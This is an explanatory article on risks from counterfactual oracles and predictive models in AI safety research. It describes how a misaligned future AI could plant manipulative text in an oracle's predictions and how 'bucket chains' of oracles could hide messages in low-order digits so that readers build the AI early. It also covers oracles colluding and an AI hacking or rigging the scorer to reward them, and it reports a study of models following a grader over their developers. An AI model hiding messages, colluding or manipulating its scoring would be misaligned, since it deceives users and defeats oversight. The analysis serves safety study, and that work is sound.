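# Oracle predictions of futures shaped by other AI systems

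## What counterfactual oracles and conditioned predictive models predict

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Many of the questions people would want to ask it are about the future, such as what a share will cost next month, which treatment will help a patient, or which climate policy will work. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) count it as an advantage that oracles do not act on the world directly or plan over long periods. But people still receive their answers and act on them.

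Two designs are meant to keep an answer from shaping the events it describes. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. A predictive model outputs what it expects its data source to show, given the data it already has; large language models are the best-known candidates. Its user can condition it by supplying an observation for it to take as given, and that observation can indicate that nobody uses the model's output. Neither design removes other AI systems from the predicted world, so an accurate prediction reproduces what those systems do and write, including any text that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) wrote to influence its readers. Researchers raised this concern about counterfactual oracles in 2019 and developed it for predictive models in 2022 and 2023.

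### Why accuracy can reward influence

The standard way to get honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the announced probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.3. This holds only if the announcement doesn't change the chance of rain. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) drops that assumption and lets the true probability depend on the announcement, as a function φ(p). In that model, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecaster for manipulating the outcome.

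Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it equals what the forecaster believes once the prediction is out. A question can have several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 or 0.9 makes that answer correct, and 0.8 is also a fixed point, though an unstable one. Under the quadratic rule the expected penalty at a fixed point is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.16 for 0.8. The rule therefore penalises 0.8 more because it is less certain, but gives no reason to prefer 0.9, where the startup will probably succeed, over 0.1, where it will probably fail. Something the founder didn't ask for must decide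 between them. Heitzig sees the danger in this freedom to choose, since people consult forecasters in order to let the answer influence them.

Everitt and colleagues describe a widely trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. The company goes bankrupt because people believe the prediction, and the system receives full reward for accuracy. Hudson and Treutlein (2023) take this worry further in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Human life is hard to forecast, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

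A trained system won't necessarily do what the score rewards. In historical training data, the model's own answers never changed an outcome. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on such data therefore favors neither exploiting the model's influence nor ignoring it. How the model will generalize once people start reading its answers is an open question.

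### The counterfactual oracle

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a reward rule under which influencing the reader earns nothing. The procedure runs as follows.

1. A user asks a question and fixes how to check the answer later, for instance against the closing price of a share in seven days.
2. The oracle puts its answer, *a*, into a sealed store that nobody can read yet.
3. A random device outside the oracle's control decides, with a small probability ε, whether to erase the answer. Erasure hides it from every person, while an automatic scorer keeps a copy.
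4. If erasure occurs, the scorer waits for the outcome *y* and pays the oracle S(a, y), a score for accuracy. If it does not occur, the user reads the answer and the oracle gets zero, whatever happens afterwards.

In one line, with I equal to 1 if erasure occurs and 0 otherwise:

reward = I × S(a, y)

The expected reward for an answer *a* is therefore ε times the expected value of S(a, y) given erasure. The factor ε scales every answer's reward equally, so it does not change which answer is best. Given erasure, nobody has read *a*, so *y* does not depend on it. The best answer is then an honest forecast of the erasure world, meaning what happens if erasure occurs.

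In a made-up example, an oracle is asked for the price, a week ahead, of a share that trades at 100 dollars. The erasure probability is 1 in 1,000, and the score is minus the squared error. Without a forecast, the price will end at 90 or 110 with equal chance. A published forecast of 100 leaves those odds unchanged, but a published forecast of 60 starts a sell-off that reliably ends within a dollar of 60. An ordinary oracle loses 100 points on average by announcing 100 and at most 1 point by announcing 60, so it scores better by causing the crash. A counterfactual oracle scores zero in the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which someone reads the forecast. In the remaining case there is no sell-off, and the average squared error is 100 for an answer of 100 and 1,700 for an answer of 60. Weighted by 1 in 1,000, the expected rewards are −0.1 and −1.7, so the oracle does best by answering 100, and the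 user will almost always get to read that answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes the same arrangement as randomly alternating between a read mode, where the reward is always zero, and a reward mode, where nobody reads the answer. The oracle has an incentive to influence the world only in reward mode, when it can't do so because its answer goes unread.

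Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that erasure, in machine-learning terms, means the current question has become a training example. The selection comes after the answer and the system cannot foresee it, so the system cannot tell training questions from ordinary ones, and good behaviour on the training questions should carry over to the rest. Wei Dai also warns that, as with most machine learning, training may produce a system that pursues something other than the intended reward.

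Learning this way is slow. With one question a week and the erasure probability from the share example, a developer would wait about 19 years, on average, for a single training example. Any practical version would need many questions in parallel or far more frequent erasure. Hudson and Treutlein also point out that users whose answer is erased will still want it and will ask again in other words. If they read the second answer and act on it, the oracle has already influenced the outcome used to score the erased one. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a post offering 1,000 dollars for good questions to put to an oracle, guards against longer-term manipulation by confining the oracle to single episodes. The oracle gets its reward by the end of the episode, answers no further questions before then, and has no stake in later episodes.

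Armstrong's contest also covered the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of permitted answers. People do read its answer, and their reactions can still make it come true, but having so few options gives the oracle little opportunity to manipulate them. A user might ask it which research team to fund, pick a second team at random, and reward the oracle if its choice has done better after a year.

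Another drawback of a counterfactual oracle is that it describes a world its readers are not in, since anyone who reads the answer knows that erasure did not occur. Heitzig objects that when the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer is about the wrong world, and Armstrong concedes that it may mean nothing real to its readers. Users can sometimes arrange the erasure world to suit the question. In Armstrong's example, they commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if erasure occurs and then comparing the results. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently come out ahead. A team that would do well in that trial is probably also a good bet if someone reads the answer.

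### Predictive models, cameras and conditions

Hubinger and colleagues ask how much one could achieve with a system that only predicts its data. They suppose that a sufficiently advanced language model contains hidden states that represent aspects of the world, and a model of the process that turns the world into data. They call this process the camera. In a security system it is a literal camera. For a language model it is the whole chain from events in the world to what people put on the internet, and then to what developers scrape, filter and convert into training text. Users cannot get information from the model that could never pass through the camera. This view is conceptual, and the paper lists rivals to it, including that a language model is a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues find their view plausible for models trained only to predict text,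 but are less sure of it for models fine-tuned on human ratings.

A condition fixes part of what the camera recorded. Given a prompt, the model infers which states of the world would probably have produced that text, and then predicts what else the camera would show in those worlds. Write *c* for the condition, *w* for a possible state of the world and *o* for the next observation:

P(o | c) = Σ P(o | w, c) × P(w | c), summing over all w, where P(w | c) is proportional to P(c | w) × P(w)

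The model gives a world more weight if it was likely to begin with and if it would probably have produced the condition. The model can therefore infer earlier facts from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is almost certainly there today, even though the find doesn't cause it to be there. The inference also depends on what information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on Hubinger leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to be near his family, but one with the information that he grew up there might infer an earthquake instead.

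This machinery makes conditioning useful. A user can supply an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from a year later, and the model has to infer what happened during that year.

A user can condition the model on what a camera shows, but not on the fact that what it shows is real. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from Paul Christiano and co-authors, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. Footage that shows the diamond tomorrow is consistent with a world in which the diamond is safe and with one in which a thief has taken it and put a screen with its picture in front of the lens. P(c | w) is close to 1 in both worlds, so conditioning on the footage does not separate them, and the prediction depends on the prior probability the model assigns to theft.

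The same happens with text. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The new heading made a document that claims a solution more likely, but such a document need not contain one. A user can add further observations, such as signed endorsements or a web address and date, but someone could fake or mislabel those too.

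In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing the training data to get past this limit. Before training, a processing step would rewrite most text as a record that someone claimed x, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses would be written in plain factual form. A user could then ask how probable x is, whereas a language model would predict what people write about x. This works only if the predictor learns what x means apart from anyone's claims about it. So far, they have set out requirements for the processing step but not a finished algorithm.

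### The other AI systems in the predicted world

A user of a predictive model can imitate erasure by conditioning on nobody seeing the model's output. Conditioning on everybody ignoring the output is risky because people seldom build a powerful predictor and then ignore it, and an unlikely condition can make the model assign more probability to a misaligned AI secretly influencing events. Hubinger and colleagues prefer that the developers commit in advance to letting a true random number generator decide whether anyone looks at the output. The user then conditions on the number that means nobody looks. Hubinger and colleagues note that this approach is closely related to the counterfactual oracle. However, a counterfactual oracle learns from real erasures and real outcomes, while the predictive model gets only an observation that a random draw came out a certain way, which a capable enough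 AI in the predicted world might have faked.

Even if the erasure, or the condition that imitates it, works perfectly, the outcome *y* still depends on *z*, the output of every other AI system at work before the outcome. Erasure removes the effect of the oracle's answer *a* on *y* but leaves the effect of *z*. That effect has to remain, because *z* is part of what will happen and a forecast that left it out would be wrong. In the share example, suppose another firm's AI system publishes a forecast of 80 and traders believe it. The price in the erasure world then falls to 80, so the counterfactual oracle's correct answer is 80, a price brought about by the other system's forecast and not by the oracle.

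Text can carry far more of the other system's intentions than a single price can. One entry in Armstrong's contest proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for the posts that would rank highest on an AI safety forum in some future period, arguing that these would resemble what the researchers would have written themselves. An objection in the same comment thread was that an AI system might have written some of those posts to manipulate their readers, in which case an accurate answer would reproduce the manipulation. A language model conditioned on nobody reading its output has the same problem, since the world it predicts still contains all the other authors whose text it could be predicting. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the condition probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems. A condition can only state an observation, so it can make such a world more probable but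 never certain.

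## How another AI system's message reaches the reader of a prediction

The erasure rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) does not affect the motives of any other AI system whose text the oracle has to predict. Considering just one oracle that answers honestly, and one step from the predicted world to the reader, is enough to show how such text arrives.

### A message from a week ahead

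A commenter on *Contest*, cousin_it, suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message from its users to their past selves. The users commit that, if erasure occurs, they will watch what happens for a week and then write the most useful message they can. The message could contain anything, such as lottery numbers, scientific papers, the locations of disasters, or even the whole internet if the oracle's answer had no size limit.

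The oracle uses today's information to infer what the users would write in a week. No message travels back in time, so the predicted message is only as good as that inference. If the erasure probability is 1 in 1,000, as in the share example, the users nearly always read the predicted message at once, and nobody then has to write the real one.

Now suppose a misaligned AI will start running on the fourth day of that week if erasure occurs. Its text can reach the reader as follows.

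1. On day 0 the oracle receives the question. To earn a reward, its answer must match the message that the users will write on day 7 of the erasure world.
2. In that world, the AI starts running on day 4 and by day 7 has control over the message. It might have broken into the users' computers, talked them into a particular wording, or planted the documents they draw on.
3. An oracle capable enough to foresee this gives the AI's text as its answer on day 0.
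4. Erasure does not occur. The users read the text on day 0, four days before the AI would have existed. If the text persuades them to run a program that contains the AI, the AI exists from that day.

The oracle is honest, and a more accurate one would copy the other AI's message more faithfully. The users have no obvious reason to be suspicious, since they asked for a message from themselves and apparently received one. cousin_it called such links "retrocausal" and thought that a future AI could use them to make its own existence much more likely. The warning covered both ordinary and counterfactual oracles, provided their answers have room for a message, as a page of text does. A single price has little room for one.

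The scoring rule affects how likely an AI must be to control the message before its text becomes the oracle's best answer. Suppose the oracle gives the AI only a 1% chance of control, and an answer scores 1 if it exactly matches the message and 0 otherwise. People could word a message in many ways, so the most likely human text might have a one-in-a-million chance. If the AI would always write the same text, that text has a 1% chance. It is the oracle's best answer because it is 10,000 times more likely than the leading human text. If similar content also earned credit, the best answer might instead be close to the typical human message. A language model that samples its output from its predictions would produce the AI's text about once in 100 runs.

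In another contest entry, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle for the articles of a future newspaper or journal, partly to get early notice of disasters. Wei Dai added that the oracle cannot predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or the scorer that gives it feedback, so its forecasts might create a false sense of security. The oracle receives no reward in a week when the scorer stops working, whatever it answered, so its best answer describes only the weeks in which the scorer survives. The forecast would therefore not show a takeover by an AI that destroyed the scorer. An AI that took over and left the scorer running could write the newspaper articles that the oracle predicts for its users.

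### Accidental and deliberate transmission

An AI in the erasure world can harm the oracle's reader without having any information about the oracle. It may write propaganda for the people around it, release software with a hidden weakness, or publish research that steers a field toward designs that suit it. Accidental transmission occurs if the users copy any of this into their message, because the oracle then predicts it and the reader receives it. The material may well still work, since the prediction's readers are the same people the AI wrote it to influence, apart from a week's experience.

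In deliberate transmission, the AI has worked out that an oracle is predicting its text, and it writes for whoever will read the prediction. It can tailor the text to the reader's circumstances, for instance by supplying plans for building the AI early. Unlike accidental transmission, this requires the AI to know about the prediction and to have a reason to care about readers in a course of events that, from its perspective, did not happen.

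Chris Leong had raised the objection to predicting an AI safety forum's best posts earlier in the same thread. The objection does not depend on whether the AI has the oracle in mind, since the AI would be targeting the forum's members either way. Wei Dai, who had proposed the question, replied that if manipulated posts were a realistic concern for the relevant period, the oracle could instead predict a private forum inside a research team. A private forum would keep out an AI posting under a false name, but it would do less against an AI that influenced the team's members elsewhere or helped them draft their posts.

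Wei Dai wrote that he had not grasped how general Leong's point was until he read cousin_it's objection. The point also seemed to affect Paul Christiano's proposal for counterfactual oversight, in which an AI system consults a person on a very small fraction of its decisions and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would have said. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this as a counterfactual oracle applied to human imitation. Because the system consults the person so rarely, the person can take a long time to give feedback, but this also gives any misaligned AI in that world more time to influence what the person says.

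A prediction of human advice can be acted on without a human reading it. In one of Wei Dai's entries, the oracle predicted which actions a committee would recommend, and those actions were then carried out. Wei Dai saw little difference between this and cousin_it's proposal, since the committee could recommend showing the operator a message, and cousin_it's message could recommend an action. The remaining difference is that the committee version connects the oracle's output directly to machinery, which lets it act faster, while cousin_it's version keeps a person in between, and only that person could notice something wrong with the text.

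Wei Dai extended the worry to methods that include human imitation. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in a range, such as those a person might take. Iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. A contest entry by the user evhub would run IDA on a counterfactual oracle. When erasure occurs, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and the oracle is scored on how close its prediction came to the person's answer. Because the person's answer relies on many other predictions, manipulative text in one of them could end up in the main answer.

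Text can even be written to spread in this way. In a reply to evhub's entry in the *Contest* thread, a commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for returning that same argument. Anyone who accepted the argument would give the answer the oracle had predicted. The commenter was discussing an oracle that looks for easy matches, but a similar argument from another AI could also pass from question to question.

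### Why an AI would write to readers in another world

An AI can transmit a message accidentally just by doing what it already does in its own world. Deliberate transmission is harder to explain because, as Wei Dai pointed out to cousin_it, with a counterfactual oracle the AI has to give something up in its own world to take over a world in which erasure did not occur. It would do so only if it solved the counterfactual mugging problem in a particular way.

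Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) sets out the problem. Omega, a being that predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the player 10,000 dollars, but only if the player would have paid on tails. The player hears about all this after the coin has landed tails. Paying now brings no benefit, because the coin will not land again. Viewed from before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

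0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A player who had known about the game in advance could have signed a contract to lose 1,000 dollars for refusing. Nesov excludes this by having the player learn of the game too late.

The parallel with the oracle is close:

| Counterfactual mugging | A message through a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|
| The coin lands tails | Erasure occurs |
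| Omega predicts whether the player would pay | The oracle predicts what the AI would write |
| The player gives up 100 dollars | The AI writes for the oracle's reader, at a cost c to its goals |
| On heads, a player who would have paid receives 10,000 dollars | If people read the answer and act on it, the AI's goals gain G |

Let ε be the probability of erasure, as before, and let q be the chance that the plan succeeds when erasure does not occur. For that, the oracle has to reproduce the text and the reader has to act on it. An agent choosing its policy as if the draw were still to come will send the message if

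(1 − ε)qG > εc

Nesov's game is the case where ε is 0.5 and q is 1. For an oracle with an erasure probability of 0.001 and a loss one hundredth the size of the gain, q has to exceed only about 0.00001. If erasure occurred half the time, the threshold would be 0.01. Developers have good reason to keep erasure rare, because users get no answer when it happens. But rare erasure also means that the AI, choosing its policy in advance, expects to take the loss very rarely.

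An AI that already controls the erasure world loses almost nothing by writing a page of text, but one that is still hiding could expose itself if the users notice that the message is not what they meant to write.

The threshold of one in 100,000 also assumes that a failed message does the AI no harm in the world where people read it. That is doubtful. Readers who recognize the manipulation have learned that a misaligned AI would probably have appeared within a week, and they can start looking for whoever is about to build it. If r is the chance of this and L is the AI's loss when it happens, the condition becomes

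(1 − ε)(qG − rL) > εc

If r is one half and L is a tenth of G, q must exceed about 0.05, roughly 5,000 times the earlier figure. In a reply to Nesov's post, a commenter added a second being to the original game, No-mega, which gives 10,000 dollars only to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Whether paying is the better policy then depends on how likely the player is to meet each being.

All of these conditions assume that the AI reasons from the standpoint before the draw. An AI that reasons only from the situation it is in would lose something by sending the message and gain nothing, so it does not send it. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that the standard decision theories differ in the same way. Agents that follow causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, or evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they are evidence for, refuse to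 pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Wei Dai put the word "correctly" in quotation marks when describing an AI that solves the problem by paying, and philosophers and decision theorists who reject updateless reasoning would dispute that paying is correct.

The case for paying looks stronger in a symmetrical version of the game, where Omega asks for 100 dollars however the coin lands and pays 10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Players who pay always gain 9,900 dollars, and players who refuse get nothing. The oracle case is not symmetrical, because only the erasure world's text gets predicted, and an AI in the world where people read the answer does nothing in return for the AI that wrote it.

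An AI that accepts the general case for paying may still have no reason to pay here. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) examines why an agent that does not already act in accordance with updateless decision theory (UDT) might start to. An agent that expects to face problems like Nesov's can do better on average by committing now to pay when they arise. This reason does not apply to an agent that was in the problem before it could commit, and the AI on day 4 is close to that position because erasure occurred before it existed.

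The AI might still commit to sending the message before finding out that erasure had occurred. Whether it would then send the message depends on the decision theory it started from. A causal reasoner would not, because its commitment cannot have caused a prediction the oracle made on day 0. An evidential reasoner might, because it could treat the commitment as evidence of what the oracle had predicted. If the AI's training data already contained the news of the erasure, a commitment would come too late for the evidential reasoner too.

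The AI might also send the message because it cares directly about what happens in worlds other than its own. If it also used evidential reasoning, it could send the message even if it had known about the erasure from the start, provided it gave enough credence to a world in which people read the answer. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that all outcomes of a quantum event occur, in different branches. In a postscript, Nesov ruled out one version of this motive by stipulating that the coin gives the same result in almost all branches. That stipulation would no longer hold if developers used a quantum random number generator to decide whether erasure occurred. On the many-worlds view, the oracle's readers would then exist, in branches with 999 times the weight of those in which erasure occurred. For an AI that accepted this view and valued all branches by their weight,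 the condition (1 − ε)qG > εc would apply again.

### If the AI may itself be part of the prediction

An oracle might predict what an AI will write by running something very like that AI. The AI then cannot be sure whether it is in the erasure world on day 7 or inside the oracle's computation on day 0. If it is inside the computation, its text becomes the oracle's answer, and people will probably read it. So even a causal reasoner has something to gain by writing for those readers.

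Let s be the probability the AI gives to being inside the computation. Anything it gives up there costs nothing outside, so it will send the message if

s(1 − ε)qG > (1 − s)c

With s at one half and the other numbers as before, q must exceed about 0.01, which is 1,000 times the threshold for an agent choosing its policy in advance, because the rarity of erasure no longer reduces the expected loss. With s at 1%, the message must be almost certain to succeed. A causal reasoner will therefore send a message only if it considers being simulated a serious possibility.

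*Disentangling four motivations* points out that this reasoning fits poorly with the original game, in which Omega is honest and has told the player that the coin landed tails. The AI in the erasure world has no comparable guarantee, so the doubt is better founded there. However, simulating a powerful AI in full would take a lot of computation, and a coarse simulation might write something different from the original. Omega could also test a player's reasoning on a copy with different goals, which would have no interest in helping the original. For example, it could test a paperclip maximizer's reasoning on a copy that wants staplers instead. An oracle has less freedom to change the AI's goals, because it needs the text that the actual AI would write.

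It is also unclear how the AI should set s. There is no agreed theory of how to assign a probability to being one copy rather than another, and some of the proposed theories, combined with particular decision theories, lead an agent to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. An oracle might also predict the message without running anything like the AI, much as a person can often guess what a friend will say. There would then be no copy, though the AI may have no way to find this out.

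### Whether to use such oracles at all

cousin_it went on to enter the objection in the contest, proposing that high-bandwidth counterfactual oracles are dangerous and that people should not use them. Widespread use, he argued, would probably make a misaligned AI more likely and bring it about sooner. He also feared that a series of oracles could relay a message from decades ahead.

He thought the danger would be greatest if the effort to build safe AI came to depend on oracles. The predictions come from the erasure world, where nobody reads the oracles' answers. Safety researchers there have lost their main tool while other people's AI projects carry on, so a misaligned AI is more likely to appear than in a world where the oracles are working. This danger grows as oracles become more useful to safety researchers. It also depends on how much an erasure hides. Losing one answer among thousands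 would hardly slow a research program, but a draw that hid every oracle's answers for a year could stop it.

Wei Dai thought cousin_it's conclusion was too absolute, because using such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities. cousin_it agreed, and also accepted that a counterfactual oracle transmits a deliberate message only if the AI is willing to give something up in its own world.

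Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports that cousin_it received 150 dollars, the largest award outside the main prizes, for finding the problem with relayed messages. Wei Dai won the main prize for questions to a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong judged that the best suggestions had the oracle report what people would have achieved by doing some difficult piece of work, and that Wei Dai's were the most useful of these. The answers to such questions are long, original texts from the erasure world, which leaves plenty of room for another AI's writing to reach the reader.

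The most important probability is that a misaligned AI gets its text into the answer. During the contest, Wei Dai asked whether entrants should imagine a world much like today's or one containing many AI systems almost as capable as the oracle. Armstrong did not specify, and said he would weigh an entry's benefits against the assumptions it needed.

Whether using an oracle is the safer choice depends on how often its answers carry a misaligned AI's text, as some invented figures show. Suppose users ask one question a week, each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying such text, and readers act on it half the time. If the weeks are independent, the chance that readers act on such text at least once in a year is about 0.26%. If a year of answers would also lower the chance of an equally bad outcome from other causes by one percentage point, using the oracle is safer. If the chance per answer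 is instead 1 in 100, the yearly risk is about 23%, far more than the same benefit would offset. cousin_it advised using oracles less as the risk of misaligned AI grows, which is also when safety researchers would most want their help.

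## Oracles rewarded by a future AI and chains of overlapping predictions

An oracle can expose its readers only to AI systems that would exist before the end of its prediction horizon, which is the time between the question and the moment it predicts. An oracle with a one-week horizon has no reason to repeat the text of an AI that will first run next year. A series of oracles with overlapping horizons can get around this limit, because the AI's influence can pass from the last oracle to the one before it, and so on back to the present. Armstrong called such a series a bucket chain.

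An AI can exert this influence in two ways. In cousin_it's version, people and honest oracles pass on the AI's text. In Armstrong's version, a future AI rewards each oracle for an answer that leads people to build the AI sooner. This works only if the oracle pursues reward.

### People who pass messages on

In the *Contest* thread, cousin_it suggested asking for a message from one week ahead, then warned about a "bucket brigade" of such messages. Suppose the users ask for one every Monday. On day 0 the oracle predicts what they will write on day 7 of the erasure world. Before writing on day 7, the users there can ask the oracle for a message from day 14 and copy the useful parts into their own. The answer on day 0 then contains material from two weeks ahead, and 52 steps would reach a year ahead. If an AI controls the message in week 52, each group of users may copy the AI's text into the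 message for the week before.

The text can also reach earlier oracles without anyone setting up a relay. If it persuades its readers to run the AI a week early, that AI can write the message that a still earlier oracle predicts. cousin_it thought messages could spread backwards like this from decades ahead, through oracles whose prediction ranges overlap in time.

The chance that the text survives depends on how the oracle chooses its answer. Suppose each group of users copies the AI's text with a probability of 90%. A language model that samples its output from its predictions would carry the text through 52 steps about 0.4% of the time. An oracle that always gives the most likely message would carry it through every time, because the AI's text is the most likely message at each step. In both cases every oracle is honest, and none has to pursue reward.

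### An AI that pays for an answer

In 2019 Armstrong analysed an oracle that instead chooses whichever answer earns it the most reward. An AI that takes over the erasure world controls what the scorer measures. If the question was about a share price, the AI can move the price to match the oracle's answer, or break into the scoring system and enter the maximum reward. The AI does this only if the stored answer contains a message that would have led readers to build the AI earlier. An oracle that foresees this earns the most by including the message.

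The usual argument for counterfactual oracles fails here because it assumes that nobody in the erasure world has read the answer. An AI that opens the scorer's stored copy can read the answer and choose the outcome to match. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* makes its guarantee conditional on the scoring system being safe from manipulation, but the AI can manipulate the share price instead, which the scorer then records correctly.

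Including the message may barely increase the oracle's expected error. Armstrong suggested that the oracle could put it in the less significant digits of a number. In the earlier share example, an honest forecast of 100 has an expected squared error of 100. Using the digits from the third decimal place onward for a message changes the forecast by less than 0.01 and raises the expected squared error by less than 0.0001. Let p be the chance that an AI arises in time, is willing to reward the oracle, and makes the forecast exactly right. The message then reduces the expected squared error by 100p, so the oracle benefits from including it once p exceeds about one in a million.

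### A ten-day example

Suppose a company asks an oracle at noon each day to predict a share price two days ahead. If every oracle answered honestly, a misaligned AI would arise on the afternoon of day 10. Readers who act on a message can have the AI running by the same evening.

The day-9 oracle predicts the price at noon on day 11. If erasure hides its answer, the AI still arises on day 10, finds the stored copy, and rewards the oracle by setting the price to match. The AI benefits from this only in the far more likely case where erasure does not occur, in which people read the message on day 9 and the AI is running that evening.

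The day-8 oracle predicts the price at noon on day 10, a few hours too early for the original AI to reward it. However, each answer has its own random draw, so in the day-8 oracle's erasure world, nobody reads the day-8 answer but people read the day-9 answer as usual. Those people build the AI on the evening of day 9. By noon on day 10, this AI can set the price to match the stored day-8 answer if that answer contained the message. The day-7 oracle can then earn a reward in the same way.

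| Oracle asked on | World in which an AI pays | World in which the message takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Day 9 | Nobody reads the day-9 answer; the AI arises by itself on day 10 and sets the day-11 price | People read the day-9 answer and run the AI on day 9 |
| Day 8 | Nobody reads the day-8 answer; people read the day-9 answer, run the AI on day 9, and it sets the day-10 price | People read the day-8 answer and run the AI on day 8 |
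| Day 7 | Nobody reads the day-7 answer; people read the day-8 answer, run the AI on day 8, and it sets the day-9 price | People read the day-7 answer and run the AI on day 7 |

If the company asked its first question on day 1, the AI would be running that evening, nine days early. The events in the table need not happen. The day-1 oracle only has to work out what the day-2 oracle would answer, which depends on what the day-3 oracle would answer, and so on up to day 10.

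The chain can also start from an AI that is unlikely to arise. If its chance of arising on day 10 is 1 in 1,000, that is still far above the one in a million that makes the message worthwhile, so the day-9 oracle includes the message. In the day-8 oracle's erasure world, people read the day-9 message in 999 cases out of 1,000. If the message works on half of them, the day-8 oracle receives its reward about half the time, so the low probability of the original AI affects only the last oracle in the series.

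### What the chain depends on

The horizons have to overlap by enough. Let h be the prediction horizon, s the gap between one question and the next, and b the time from people reading a message to the AI controlling the outcome. An AI that arises from one answer can pay the previous oracle only if

s + b < h

In the example, the questions are one day apart, the AI needs less than a day, and each oracle predicts two days ahead. If the questions were two days apart, the previous price would already have settled. Armstrong noted that the horizons can be any length as long as they overlap and the AI has the time and power to affect what an earlier oracle is predicting. A message that only prepares the way for an AI at some later date therefore breaks the chain.

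The AI must also be willing to give something up in its own world for a gain in another, as in counterfactual mugging. The oracle doesn't need this unusual reasoning, because it receives its reward in the same world where it is scored. Armstrong added that some well-intentioned AI designs might also use the chain, which would be far less harmful.

An oracle that only predicts would have no use for a future AI's reward. Armstrong showed elsewhere that the counterfactual design can work without any reward. In that version, a sequence predictor receives a history of past observations, with a special symbol marking each erasure, and outputs what it expects to follow when that symbol appears. Such a predictor could still pass on an AI's text in the way cousin_it feared. If an AI would make certain answers come true, any of several answers could turn out to be correct. Hudson and Treutlein point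 out that a system that truthfully reports its estimates has no preference among such answers, while a system that maximizes its expected score chooses the highest-scoring answer.

There is some evidence that training can produce systems that pursue reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, that prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies' styles then differ in the direction their graders reward, the model is following the grader over the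 other authority.

This difference grew during training, while differences between authorities other than the grader stayed closer to zero. In one honesty test, Højmark and colleagues had the model promise not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended much more on what the documents described the grader as rewarding than it had for an early version. To check their method, they also measured a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

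These results make Armstrong's assumption more plausible for oracles trained by reinforcement learning. They do not show that a model would accept a reward from an AI that had seized control of the outcome, because the tests included no such AI. However, the chain would not require the oracle to plan far ahead, because the reward arrives before its current question is settled. Hubinger and colleagues propose a test closer to this deal. The experimenter tells a model that someone will later simulate it answering the same question, and will reward it heavily if it now gives an answer that scores badly on its objective.

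### Whether oracles could create an AI that nobody was going to build

Armstrong originally claimed that a bucket chain can hasten the arrival of a misaligned AI but cannot create one. In the example, if no AI would arise on day 10, nothing would reward the day-9 oracle, so its answer would contain no message. Nobody would then build an AI on day 9 to reward the day-8 oracle, and the same holds for every earlier day.

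A commenter questioned this by asking whether two oracles that run at the same time and have independent erasures could cooperate to bring about an AI that rewards both. Armstrong later added a note to his analysis accepting that oracles able to cooperate without communicating could produce a misaligned AI directly.

Suppose companies A and B each ask their own counterfactual oracle for a share price at the same moment, and each oracle has an erasure probability of 1 in 1,000. Either oracle can include a design for an AI that will reward the other oracle if the other's answer also contains such a design. Assume people who read a design always build the AI in time. With the numbers from the share example, oracle A's expected squared error when erasure hides its answer is as follows.

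| | B's answer is honest | B's answer contains a design |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer is honest | 100 | 100 |
| A's answer contains a design | 100.0001 | 0.1 |

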